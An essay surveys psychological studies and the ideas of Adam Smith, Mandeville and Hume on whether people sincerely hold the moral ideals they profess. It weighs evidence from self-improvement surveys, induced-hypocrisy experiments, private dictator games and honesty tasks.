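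Evan Westra, in *Virtue Signaling and Moral Progress*, defends virtue signaling in a way that depends less on the speakers' sincerity. People follow many norms partly because they expect others to disapprove if they don't. When drivers hear their friends condemn drink-driving, they learn that they would lose respect by doing it, and some will stop. This can work even if a few of the friends drive home drunk themselves, as long as the drivers don't find out. Someone who condemns drink-driving purely to win approval still has to judge what the people around him approve of, so his words are fairly good evidence of what his audience admires, even though they may be poor evidence of what he wants.

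## What moral changes people say they want in themselves

When psychologists ask people what they would like to change about themselves, moral traits come near the bottom. If people described the person they wish to be mainly to win esteem, moral traits should come near the top, because they are among the traits others admire most. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016) had Americans rate 30 traits for desirability, and "trustworthy" came first and "honest" second.

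### Calmer before kinder

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, on a scale from −2 (much less of the trait) to +2 (much more). Participants also nominated people who knew them well, 958 of whom rated them in the same way. Participants wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. Their acquaintances had similar priorities for them, but wanted them to change less overall.

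Participants also chose their three most important goals from a list of 21. *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that 48% of one group chose becoming less anxious and 44% chose becoming less depressed. Only 9% chose becoming more compassionate, and 3% chose becoming more moral in general. If participants had picked at random, about 14% would have chosen each goal. Listing compassion and general morality separately may have lowered the percentage for each, but anxiety, depression and emotional volatility were also listed separately, and all three were popular.

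These participants were psychology students, but older people answer in much the same way. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) surveyed 2,792 German-speaking adults, whose median age was 46, and then 6,787 English speakers on 24 good traits. On average, people wanted more of all 24, but they were less keen to increase their honesty, fairness and kindness than most of the others.

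Gander and Wagner offered 1,018 of the German speakers eight weeks of training in one trait, which they chose from the five they had most wanted to increase. Self-regulation was the most popular choice, at 16%, followed by zest and hope. Only 3% chose honesty, 1% kindness and fewer than 1% fairness. These choices were not an independent test of the earlier answers, because people could choose only from their top five. They had also signed up for a programme that promised to make them happier, so they may have cared about happiness more than most people do.

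Yudkowsky guessed that most people yearn to be better than they are. These results partly support him, since people do want to be somewhat more honest and kind. But their strongest wishes are mainly to be calmer, livelier and more disciplined. The Arbital restatement of his proposal replaces "the people we wished we were" with something close to self-discipline.

### Wishing for a virtue or claiming it

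People's wishes about themselves could be mostly for show even though moral traits rank low among them. Someone who wants to look honest can simply say that he already is. Saying that he wishes to be more honest could even harm his reputation, because it implies that he sometimes lies, while wishing to be less anxious implies nothing so damaging.

Jonathan Berman, who studies these wishes with Sun, makes a similar point in *What's in it for me?*, a London Business School article about their research. He thinks it is easier to admit to being disorganized than to being less moral than one should be. Leach and Iyer (2023), in *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, likewise argue that people's desire to think well of themselves can outweigh their desire to improve. They add that Japanese people tend to be more self-critical than Western psychologists usually assume people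 to be, so surveys of English and German speakers may not show what people elsewhere wish for.

"I wish I gave more" is safer to say than "I wish I lied less", because few people think it shameful to give only a little. If people hold back because they worry about how they look, they should admit to wanting more kindness more readily than to wanting more honesty. The evidence is mixed. Compassion was a more popular goal than general morality among Sun and Goodwin's students, but Gander and Wagner's participants chose honesty for their training slightly more often than kindness.

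Even after Sun and Goodwin also accounted for how people rated themselves, participants wanted less change in moral traits than in other traits. In WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, an interview with her university, Sun explains that very introverted people usually want to feel more comfortable around others, but people who admit they aren't especially honest or compassionate tend not to feel much need to change. Someone trying to look good would be unlikely to admit a moral fault and then show little interest in fixing it, so at least some participants were answering candidly.

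However, we can't infer much about how candid people are in conversation from how candid they are in a survey. A man who ticks "no change" beside generosity may still tell his friends that he wishes he gave more, because they can think better of him for it.

### People who think they are already good

Many people may have no wish to be more honest because they believe they are honest enough. Tappin and McKay's participants rated their own honesty at 5.93 out of 7 on average, and the average person's at 4.44.

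A gap like this can be reasonable. People know themselves better than they know strangers, so they should be more cautious about strangers and rate them closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how much of the gap such caution could justify. Their method starts from the idea that a person can use her own traits as a clue to other people's. A reasonable estimate of the average person is

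a × (own rating) + b

where a measures how closely one person's self-ratings resemble everybody else's, and b is a constant. For moral traits, a is 0.85 and b is 0.61, because people describe their own morals in much the same way. For sociability, people differ more, and the values are 0.52 and 1.77. Competence belongs to a third group of traits, for which they are 0.73 and 1.04.

The table applies this formula to the average ratings. Tappin and McKay's own analysis uses the same idea but is more elaborate. It works backwards from ratings of the average person to estimate what the self-ratings should have been.

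| Trait | Own rating | Reasonable estimate of the average person | Rating people gave the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.93 | 5.65 | 4.44 |
| Fair | 5.94 | 5.66 | 4.51 |
| Competent | 5.89 | 5.34 | 4.49 |
| Cooperative | 5.50 | 4.63 | 4.64 |
| Warm | 5.13 | 4.44 | 4.48 |

Caution explains the whole gap for warmth and cooperativeness, but less than a quarter of it for honesty and fairness. *The illusion of moral superiority* (2016), a blog post about the study by the researchers, also reports that the irrational part of the gap disappeared for sociability but remained large for morality, and concludes that virtually everyone in the study irrationally inflated their own moral qualities.

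The figures are equally consistent with most people being about as honest as they say and underrating everyone else. Tappin and McKay mention that one can calculate the error as underrating others, but they prefer to treat it as overrating oneself. Their method cannot show which is right, because it uses people's average self-rating as the measure of what people are like.

Acquaintances' ratings offer a partial check on how people see their own morality. In *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that in Sun and Goodwin's data, self-ratings of general morality hardly correlated with acquaintances' ratings (r = 0.15 in one sample and 0.10 in the other). For most non-moral traits, the correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7. Gander and Wagner also compared self-ratings with ratings by others, among people who had known each other for 20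 years on average. Of their 24 traits, honesty had the weakest agreement, at 0.17.

Schwitzgebel suspects that people are poor judges of both their own morality and their friends'. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the acquaintances rated nearly everyone highly, about 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the small differences that remain are mostly noise. The acquaintances also rated participants as more moral than the participants rated themselves (4.0). This is evidence against the view that people flatter themselves, though people probably nominate friends who think well of them.

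Low scores on these questions don't show that people lack moral ideals, because people who are confident in their own morals, rightly or wrongly, may see nothing to change. A man who believes he is honest may sincerely hold honesty as an ideal without wanting to become more honest. If he learned that his friends had caught him in a dozen small lies, he might immediately want to change.

### What people expect to gain

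In *What's In It for Me?*, Sun and Berman (2025) ran four preregistered studies, each with about 100 to 300 participants, to test several explanations for why people give moral change low priority. They found no support for the idea that people think moral traits are harder to change. Participants believed they were already highly moral. They also expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and their goals, and an earlier summary of the paper reports that this mattered even after the researchers allowed for how deficient people thought they were. Participants did not think that becoming more moral would make their lives worse, according to the London Business School article, but they expected to gain more from becoming more efficient or less anxious.

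Gander and Wagner's results support the same conclusion. When they looked only at a trait's connection with morality, a stronger connection predicted a weaker desire to increase the trait. When they considered several features of each trait together, the connection with morality no longer reliably predicted this desire, but the connection with well-being did. People may therefore not be particularly averse to moral change, but give it low priority because they expect it to benefit them less.

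Schwitzgebel's less flattering explanation is that most people aim for moral mediocrity. Berman seems to agree, saying that people think it very bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no obligation to rise above it. Such a person can sincerely want to be decent, even if nobody would know, without wanting to be a saint. If she talks as though she admires saints, she is insincere only to the extent that the standard she professes is higher than the one she holds.

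In two preregistered studies described in *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023), Sun and colleagues asked 954 visitors to a moral psychology website and 864 online workers to name one change that would make them morally better. The most common answers were to become more compassionate, less reactive and more honest, in that order. People more often named something good to do more of than something bad to stop doing, though the first kind of answer is also less embarrassing to give.

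Nearly half said they most wanted to make the change for their own sake, Sun told WashU, and 16% for their immediate family. Fewer named friends, acquaintances or people in general. The more people expected the change to improve their own well-being, the more motivated they were to make it. They expected fewer benefits from honesty than from other changes, for themselves and for others.

A person who wants to improve for their own sake can still be sincere. A woman who wants to lose her temper less often because her outbursts make her miserable would want this even if nobody noticed, so her ideal is sincere. Batson would not call it moral integrity, though, because she values patience for the peace it brings her. A man who wants to be kinder so that his colleagues will like him also expects to be happier, but he would lose interest if nobody noticed his kindness. Both could truthfully answer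 "for my own sake", and the published percentages count them together.

The answer may also be less candid than it looks. Admitting self-interest is normally unflattering, but "I'm doing it for myself" can sound admirably independent. Sun and colleagues also asked everyone to name a moral change, so their results cannot show how many people already wanted one. Kara-Yakoubian adds that participants described changes they would like to make, not changes they were already trying to make.

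### Holding an ideal and displaying it

In 2002, Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published a questionnaire designed to measure caring about morality separately from displaying it. One part measures internalization, which is how central qualities such as fairness and honesty are to a person's sense of self. The other measures symbolization, which is how much the person shows these qualities to others.

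Someone with high internalization and low symbolization seems likely to have sincere ideals. Internalization also predicts moral outcomes better than symbolization does, which is why Dong and colleagues used only that part of the scale in their coin-flip experiments. But high scorers in those experiments were not reliably more honest in private. Dong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 111 studies in which moral identity was more strongly related to the good behaviour people reported than to the behaviour others observed. They suspect that the scale partly reflects people's wish to present themselves well.

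The scale also distinguishes poorly between people, because almost everybody seems to agree that they would feel good about being kind and honest. Average internalization in the three experiments was between 5.9 and 6.2 out of 7.

The goals people report also depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Moral Actor, Selfish Agent* (2014), Jeremy Frimer, Nicola Schaefer and Harrison Oakes found that when people rated the importance of various goals, they seemed to care about helping others as much as helping themselves. When they described their goals in their own words, the goals were mostly about themselves. Frimer and colleagues attribute the ratings to the "actor", the self people present, and the descriptions to the "agent", the self that decides what to do. Participants said that the agent's motives were more realistic and the actor's more idealistic.

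This fits Batson's picture of people who want to look moral while acting selfishly, but both selves in these studies come from what people said, and Frimer and colleagues did not observe anyone acting selfishly. People asked to describe their goals may mention finishing a degree or losing weight because these take planning, and leave out being a good friend because they don't think of it as a project. Calling an ideal idealistic also doesn't show that it is insincere, since people usually set their ideals above what they expect to achieve.

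Frimer's participants looked most moral when they answered with ratings. Sun and Goodwin's participants also gave ratings, yet they still gave moral change low priority, so the way the researchers asked is unlikely to explain the result.

Ratings have a more basic limit, which Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) discuss in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*. If researchers simply ask "How moral are you?", each participant applies their own standards. A woman who thinks it wrong to eat meat, and sometimes does, may give herself a lower score than a man who has never thought about it. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend treating the answers as evidence of how moral people believe they are.

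Researchers could ask people directly, "Would you still want to be more generous if nobody ever found out?" Some would say no, and one could probably believe them, because the answer does them no credit. A yes is much weaker evidence, because people who have deceived themselves about wanting to be generous would say it as sincerely as people who really want to be. The two groups might start to differ in what they say or do only when someone confronted them with how little they give.

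## Evidence that professed ideals guide conduct

Psychologists have an established procedure, called induced hypocrisy, for confronting people with the gap between what they profess and what they do. A participant first speaks up for a standard she already accepts, usually in public. She then recalls, often in private, times when she failed to meet it. Finally, she gets a chance to act on the standard, and researchers compare her with people who did only one of the first two steps or neither. "Hypocrisy" has its everyday sense here, not Batson's, and implies nothing about her motives.

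If people professed such standards purely for show, the reminder should have little effect on what they do when they think nobody is checking.

### Condoms and showers

In *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991) had college students write speeches urging people to use condoms every time they have sex. Some then recorded their speech on video, believing that high school students would watch it, and some recalled times when they had not used condoms themselves. Afterwards, students who had done both reported a stronger intention to use condoms than those who had done only one or neither.

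Intentions are easy to state, so in a study published in 1994, Stone and colleagues repeated the procedure and offered the students condoms at a large discount. Of those who had both recorded a speech and recalled their lapses, 83% bought condoms, compared with between a third and a half in the other groups. Each group had only about 18 students, though. Buying condoms is also only partly a moral act, because they protect the buyer as well as the partner.

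Saving water in a drought mostly benefits other people. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment at a Californian university that was urging everyone on campus to use less water. A researcher posing as a member of the campus water office stopped 80 women between the pool and the showers. All 80 said they were in favour of saving water. Some then answered questions about their own habits, such as whether they always turned the water off while soaping. Some printed their names on a flyer that urged others to take shorter showers and ended "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" A second researcher, who did not know what each woman had done, timed their showers.

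| Before the shower | Average time with water running | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 302 seconds | 7 of 20 |
| Answered the questions | 248 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Signed the flyer | 241 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Both steps | 221 seconds | 14 of 20 |

Women who did both used the shower for 81 seconds less than women who did neither. This was the only significant difference in shower times, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 160 seconds.

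The full results also fit the theory less well than the main comparison suggests. If people change because they realise they have preached what they don't practise, the two steps should be especially effective together. But the questions alone were associated with a saving of 54 seconds and the flyer alone with 61, and the saving with both was less than the sum of these. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that each step alone caused mild feelings of hypocrisy, because every woman had just said that she favoured saving water. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

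Another explanation is that questions about a habit make people think about it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 tests, found that asking people what they intend or expect to do shifts their behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for publication bias. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the women learned nothing new from the flyer, since a large sign in the shower room already gave the same advice, but they accept that they cannot rule the explanation out.

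### How reliable the effect is

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that inducing hypocrisy strengthened people's intentions and changed their behaviour. *Consistent or inconsistent?* (Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni, 2022) reports an average correlation of 0.35 for intentions (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.46). This is equivalent to a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

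People do not carry out everything they intend. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* pooled 47 experiments and found that raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36. If the effect of induced hypocrisy on intentions carried over to behaviour at the same rate, it would change behaviour by about 0.4 standard deviations. That is a rough guess, and direct evidence is limited because only a minority of the induced-hypocrisy studies measured behaviour, as Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues point out.

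Even the estimate for intentions may be too high. It comes from 19 studies with 1,127 participants, or about 60 each, and studies of that size greatly overestimated moral licensing. Research on related effects also gives reason for caution. Induced hypocrisy grew out of cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict and try to reduce it. In the theory's best-known experiments, people argue for something they do not believe and then come to believe it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, and Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, call the result a failed replication. They add that small samples are common throughout dissonance research. Jaubert, Fillon and colleagues (2024), in *Vicarious Dissonance*, examined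 whether people also feel dissonance when a member of their own group acts inconsistently. Their average effect of 0.41 fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

These results don't refute the water-saving study, because asking people to argue against their own view is a different procedure. But a halving like the one Jaubert and colleagues found would reduce the effect of induced hypocrisy to a modest one on intentions and a small one on behaviour.

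Bosone and colleagues gave 222 people a text about carbon emissions and asked a third of them how often in the past month they had failed to do six green things, such as driving less. These people felt more uncomfortable and embarrassed than people who only read the text, but intention to change averaged 5.39 out of 7 in both groups. Those asked about their failures also agreed more that changing was unnecessary. Their discomfort suggests that the standard mattered to them in some way, but they seem to have dealt with the discomfort by finding an excuse.

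### Holding the standard or repairing an image

People who change their behaviour after noticing their own hypocrisy may be acting on a standard they hold or trying to feel respectable again. The psychologists who devised induced hypocrisy favoured the second explanation. They thought that most people see themselves as having integrity, and that someone who notices her hypocrisy acts to restore that view of herself. On their account, even a large and reliable effect would not show that people want to live by the standard for its own sake.

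Priolo and colleagues report that recalling failures to meet a standard can change people's intentions and behaviour even when they haven't first advocated that standard publicly. Someone who has made no public speech is in less danger of looking like a hypocrite, so she is more likely to be concerned with the standard itself or with how she sees herself. The swimmers who only answered questions are an example, although they had told a stranger that they favoured saving water.

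People's motives are easier to infer when they can choose how to make amends. In 1997 Stone and others had students advocate condom use and then recall times they had failed to use condoms themselves. When students could only donate to a homeless shelter, most did. But when other students could either donate or buy condoms, most bought condoms and few donated. If they had only wanted to feel like good people again, a donation would have worked just as well, as it evidently did for the first group. Their preference for fixing the particular failure suggests that they cared about that standard, or at least about not being someone who preaches it and ignores it.

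Other research suggests that people respond to what they think others expect. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, which reports five studies with 774 participants, found larger effects among people who believed more strongly that a social norm favoured the behaviour. Its explanation is that people notice how far they have strayed from the norm and try to close the gap, which is consistent with wanting to fit in. But people who think that everyone ought to recycle, for example, probably tend to believe in recycling themselves, so a personal standard could also explain the finding.

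In *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, Mauduy and colleagues told white students in France that most students at their university disapproved of discriminating against French people of foreign origin, that most did not discriminate, or both. The students then recalled times when they had avoided, criticised or stared at a foreign person, and were given the chance to volunteer to hand out leaflets for an anti-discrimination association. Students who had been told both facts offered 45 minutes on average, compared with 25 to 30 for those told only one and 10.5 for a control group.

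The volunteers had to leave their names and email addresses, so some may have wanted to look good. The students also played a computer game in which they tossed a ball to other players, one of whom was Black. Those who had heard both facts included the Black player sooner and hesitated less before throwing to him, though they did not reliably throw to him more often. A shorter hesitation is hard to fake. But each group had only about 20 students, and the control group had neither heard about the norm nor recalled any failures, so learning that their classmates opposed discrimination may have been enough to change the students' behavior.

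These experiments are fairly good evidence that people's own failures bother them and that some people then do better. They are much weaker evidence that people do better because they value the standard itself rather than to look good to others, since other people were nearly always nearby. Even the swimmers, who did not know they were being timed, showered in an open room with other women, and some had just agreed to put their names on flyers around campus.

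### What people do when nobody can know

In an ordinary dictator game, the experimenter can usually see how much each person gave the stranger. In experiments published in 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues kept even the experimenter from seeing this. Dictators took sealed envelopes to a private spot, kept as much of the $10 as they wanted and replaced it with blank slips of paper, so nobody could tell from the outside how much money was inside. About two-thirds gave nothing, compared with about a fifth in earlier games with less privacy.

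In dictator games, where one person decides how much money to give a stranger, giving fell sharply when no one could know who gave what, which suggests that much of the usual giving depends on someone knowing. But about a third of the dictators still gave something to a stranger they would never meet, with no prospect of thanks or blame. Some of them may have given because they were handed money and an envelope for the stranger's share, and concluded that they were supposed to share. In 2007 the economist John List let dictators take money from the stranger as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave. Giving in these games therefore depends partly on what people infer from their options about how they should behave, even when no one will know what they did.

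Across a wider range of situations, observation seems to matter less. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bradley and colleagues combined 134 results on whether people behave more generously or cooperatively when others can observe them. The average correlation was about 0.14, which means that the average observed person behaved better than about 61% of unobserved people. If generosity and cooperation were almost entirely for show, this difference should be much larger.

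A correlation does not show how much good behaviour remains when people are unobserved, however. It would also be small if most people behaved badly in both conditions. The average may also hide differences between people who ignore an audience and people who respond strongly to one. Researchers have often used a photograph of a pair of eyes to make people feel watched, and *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* reports that a comprehensive meta-analysis found no overall effect of such pictures on prosocial behaviour. This is probably because people know that a photograph cannot tell anyone what they did, though it could also mean that reputation matters little. An average that includes such weak cues will understate the influence of real onlookers.

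Researchers can test whether people are honest in private by asking them to report a coin flip or die roll that nobody else sees, then comparing the reports with chance. *The truth about lies* (2019) reviews 565 experiments on dishonesty, many of them of this kind. In a separate 2019 analysis of 90 studies, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

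The wish to look honest also affects what people report. Anyone who reports the most profitable number every time looks suspicious, even if nobody can prove anything, so a person who wants to seem honest may report a lower one. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to separate the possible motives and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, because neither motive alone explained the results.

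### Paying to be held to a standard

People who fail to live by an ideal can still show that they want to by using a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder or more expensive to do later what they now think they should not do. Someone who only wants credit for an ideal can get the same benefit by talking, without risking a penalty. Someone who sincerely holds the ideal but knows she is weak-willed has good reason to use such a device.

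In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a contract that put their own money at stake on quitting. Participants paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed and lost it to charity if they failed. Eleven percent of smokers accepted the offer. Those who received it, whether or not they accepted, were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not receive it. If the offer helped only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points. The difference persisted in surprise tests after a year.

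A smoker who tells a bank that she wants to quit could be saying what she thinks the staff want to hear. She is much harder to doubt when she also hands over money that she will lose if she keeps smoking. The 89% of smokers who refused this offer may have been just as sincere. They may have distrusted the scheme, had no money to spare, believed they could quit without it, or expected to fail and lose their savings. Accepting a commitment device like this is therefore good evidence that someone holds an ideal, but a refusal is poor evidence of insincerity.

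Few such schemes concern moral ideals, probably for several reasons. A laboratory can detect nicotine, but no comparable test exists for kindness, and someone who promised to forfeit $100 for every lie would have to be trusted to report the lies. Smokers also suffer from their own weakness, whereas stinginess mainly hurts other people, so a stingy person has less reason to regret it. People's answers about the changes they want also suggest that many think they are already moral enough, and they will not pay for help with a fault they don't believe they have. Anyone who did sign up would have to admit the fault to whoever runs the scheme.

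Promises to give to charity can be checked against payments. In *Give More Tomorrow* (2011), Anna Breman reported that monthly donors to a charity agreed to increases about a third larger when the increase would start later rather than at once. Donors may have wanted to be more generous but found it hard to part with money immediately, or they may have wanted the charity's gratitude now and the expense later. Because they could cancel, agreeing showed little more than a willingness to say yes unless they kept paying.

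Some of the coin experiments come closer to a moral commitment device, although their designers had other purposes. Participants who chose a binding randomizer, or let the experimenter flip the coin, gave up the chance to cheat before they knew whether they would want to. Far fewer did so when they risked a shock, so for many of them the wish to be fair was not strong enough to outweigh that risk.

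People who profess an ideal often have mixed motives, and the mix varies from person to person. In Hoffman's dictator games, most participants kept all the money when nobody could know what they gave, but some still gave. The mix probably also varies between ideals. In private, people are more reluctant to lie than to keep money from a stranger, perhaps because nearly everyone accepts that lying for profit is wrong, while few think they owe part of a windfall to somebody they will never meet. The same person could sincerely hold honesty as an ideal and profess generosity mainly to be admired.

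## Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Abeler and colleagues found that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Adam Smith described a similar pair of desires in the eighteenth century in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. He separates the love of praise, the wish that other people think well of us, from the love of praiseworthiness, the wish to deserve their good opinion. He believes that nearly everyone has both, and that the second is stronger "in every well-formed mind".

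Adam Smith argues that if people wanted only praise, they would fake virtue and hide vice to appear fit for society. This is close to what Batson calls moral hypocrisy. The desire to deserve praise is harder to match with Batson's moral integrity, because someone who has this desire still seems to have an audience in mind. Whether her ideals are sincere depends on what she would want if the audience never found out how she acted.

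### Praise without merit, and merit without praise

Smith says that someone who praises us for a thing we did not do, or for a motive we did not have, "applauds not us, but another person". If we wanted only praise, such mistaken praise would not bother us, but he thinks it bothers any reasonable person. He admits that some people enjoy it, like the liar who entertains company with adventures he never had. He calls this vanity, and thinks the liar can enjoy the praise because he sees himself as the people he has fooled see him.

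The coin experiments give him some support. In Defever's study, people who overrode the coin flip rated their own morality much lower than honest winners rated theirs. Both groups could say they had flipped a coin and got the better task, but the cheats seem to have taken much less satisfaction in it.

In *Self-esteem and social esteem* (2020), the philosopher and economist Geoffrey Brennan thinks that Smith treats two different cases as one. In the first, a visiting speaker overhears her host calling her paper mediocre, so she can take no pleasure when he later praises it lavishly. In the second, she notices a serious flaw during the questions and he misses it. His admiration is sincere but mistaken, and Brennan finds it quite plausible that she would enjoy it. Smith partly agrees. He allows that a man may be pleased to learn that others thought him capable of something he never did, but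 adds that the man would feel ashamed if he did not correct them at once. So we learn more about the speaker from whether she mentions the flaw than from whether she enjoys the praise.

The opposite case is good conduct that nobody notices. According to Smith, a man who has behaved well sees himself as other people "would regard him if they were better informed", and this comforts him even if they never are. Smith illustrates how strong this feeling can be with people who died for fame they would not live to enjoy. If praise after death can move someone, he reasons, so can praise that would come only if the world knew the truth. But those people expected that others would praise them, and many of us care about what happens after we die, so their deaths are weak evidence that anyone cares about praise that will never come.

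Smith's example of criminals who confess is better. Some murderers whom nobody suspected have given themselves up, losing their reputations and their lives. That is hard to explain if they only wanted others to think well of them, although Smith suggests that they hoped for pity instead of horror. Murderers who live comfortably with their secret do not confess, so we cannot count them.

Undeserved blame is a difficulty for the theory, because it hurts even people who know they are innocent. In 1762 the authorities in Toulouse broke Jean Calas on the wheel for murdering his son, which he had not done. When a monk urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk himself could believe him guilty. Someone who cared only about deserving praise should find false blame as easy to dismiss as false praise. Smith gives three reasons why it is not:

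- Pain is sharper than the corresponding pleasure.
- People believe a man who turns down credit, but they may not believe a man who denies a crime.
- Nobody knows for certain what he is capable of, so other people's suspicions feed his own.

People may care about others' opinions because they treat them as evidence of their own merit. Adam Smith compares poets with mathematicians. Poets can hardly ever be sure that their work is good, so bad reviews torment them. The two best mathematicians Smith had known seemed untroubled when the public ignored their work, because a mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct. Likewise, a woman who worries about whether her friends think she is kind may be unsure whether she is kind.

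Smith doesn't claim that this explains all of our interest in praise. A man who went to court only to learn whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges, because he couldn't learn that from a verdict he had paid for. But people do seek praise by unfair means, so they must also want it for its own sake. The student who flips a coin and ignores the result is acting much like a man who bribes his judges.

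### The impartial spectator

Smith still has to explain how people who start out caring what others think of them come to have a standard of their own. He begins with how we judge other people. We admire some people and want to be admirable in the same way. To find out whether we are, we have to look at our own conduct from outside, and he holds that we then judge it by the same principle we use for everyone else's.

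At first we may picture the people around us judging our conduct. But they do not know all the facts and often have a stake in the matter, so we learn to imagine a fully informed onlooker with nothing to gain, whom Smith calls the impartial spectator or "the man within". The public still judges us first, but we can appeal its verdict to this imagined spectator.

Suppose a builder has promised a customer good timber but could use cheap timber behind the plaster. The customer will be just as pleased with either. If the builder wants only her praise, he has no reason to buy the good timber. He gains one if he wants the approval of an imagined spectator who can see through the plaster. He is still, in a sense, thinking about how he looks, but he can look good to this spectator only by keeping his promise.

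The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe uses the same device in a recent theory of moral reasons. He wants moral reasons to depend on people's desires, as Hume did, without letting each person's present desires settle what is right. In an interview (University of Illinois, *Nir Ben-Moshe's new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*, 2026), he says this requires an idealized agent who goes beyond individual motives but stays connected to them, and that the impartial spectator is that agent. Smith's approach resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what a person would want if he knew more, except that Smith asks what the person's audience would think of him if it knew more.

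### Flattery, pride and Smith's reply

Smith was answering Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born physician in London. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* recounts that in 1714 he republished a satirical poem in a larger book, *The Fable of the Bees*, with an essay on the origin of moral virtue. His best-known sentence on the subject, which The Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville* quotes, is "The moral virtues are the political offspring which flattery begot upon pride." Mandeville argued that leaders told people that restraining their appetites raised them above the animals, and that people restrained themselves because they liked the compliment.

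As Smith summarizes the view, a man who gives up something for his companions expects their praise to be worth more to him than what he gave up. He also persuades himself that he acted selflessly, because otherwise the act would not seem to deserve praise. Modern writers on self-deception and hidden motives say much the same.

Smith replies that Mandeville uses the word "vanity" for three different desires. The table shows how each responds to the cases above.

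| Desire | What the person wants | Does unearned praise satisfy it? | Is deserving praise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of virtue | To be honourable | No | Yes |
| Love of true glory | To win esteem by being honourable | No | Not entirely |
| Vanity | Esteem, earned or not | Yes | No |

He ranks them in this order. He also counts as vain anyone who wants admiration for trifles such as clothes, or who constantly needs to hear it aloud. All three desires involve other people's opinions, and he thinks this is how Mandeville makes them look alike. He accuses Mandeville of the same trick with luxury. If anything short of complete self-denial is luxury, then wearing a clean shirt is luxury, and we learn nothing about people from being told that they live in luxury.

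That is a good objection to Mandeville's vocabulary, but it does not show how many people love virtue. Mandeville could accept the three categories and put almost everyone in the last. Smith offers one way to tell the categories apart in practice. A man who wants only the esteem he has earned is easily satisfied, while a vain man always suspects slights because he secretly knows he is asking for more than he deserves. This test might help with some people, but the anxious poet would fail it too, though he may only be unsure of his work.

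The middle category also covers two kinds of people who differ in sincerity. Both would refuse credit for something they had not done. One wants to be honest and would like some recognition for it. The other wants to be admired for honesty he really has, but would not bother with it if nobody would ever know. The second man is not a fraud, but his ideal is about his reputation. Smith mostly has the first man in mind, since he describes someone who wants to merit approval and is also anxious to get it. Bee's *The Pleasure of Exchange* treats the desire for deserved approval as a motive in its own right, and argues that people in *The Wealth of Nations* even trade because they want others to confirm their own view of what they deserve.

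Smith's friend David Hume had already defended people who enjoy praise. In *Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature*, Hume says that philosophers who think everyone is selfish have made two mistakes. They noticed that good deeds bring pleasure and concluded that people do them for the pleasure. Hume replies that he enjoys helping a friend because he loves him, and does not love him for the sake of the enjoyment. The philosophers also noticed that virtuous people like praise, and concluded that such people act only to get it.

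Hume thinks that vanity differs from greed or revenge. If we find greed behind an apparently good deed, we naturally suspect that greed was the whole motive. But loving the fame of good deeds is so close to loving the deeds themselves that a person can hardly love the deeds without also loving the fame a little. People also differ in what they want to be famous for. The emperor Nero was as vain about driving a chariot as Trajan was about governing justly. Hume concludes that wanting to be famous for good deeds is "a sure proof" that a person cares about virtue itself.

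Wanting praise for virtue is some evidence of loving virtue, but Hume goes too far in calling it "sure proof." Trajan may have wanted fame for justice because he admired justice, or because the Romans did. If it was only because the Romans did, he would have taken up chariot driving if they had admired that more. The students who flipped a coin and then ignored the result also wanted credit for fairness, even though they didn't act fairly.

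### Which desire is stronger

Brennan accepts that people have both of Smith's desires but doubts that the wish to deserve esteem is usually the stronger. If it were, he argues, people would behave much the same with or without an audience. He cites a 1989 observational study in New York women's toilets, in which 80% of women washed their hands when someone else was present and 40% did when alone. Those who didn't wash could hardly have deceived themselves about it. Women who wanted to be clean should have washed even when alone, and a stranger's presence should have made no difference to those who didn't care.

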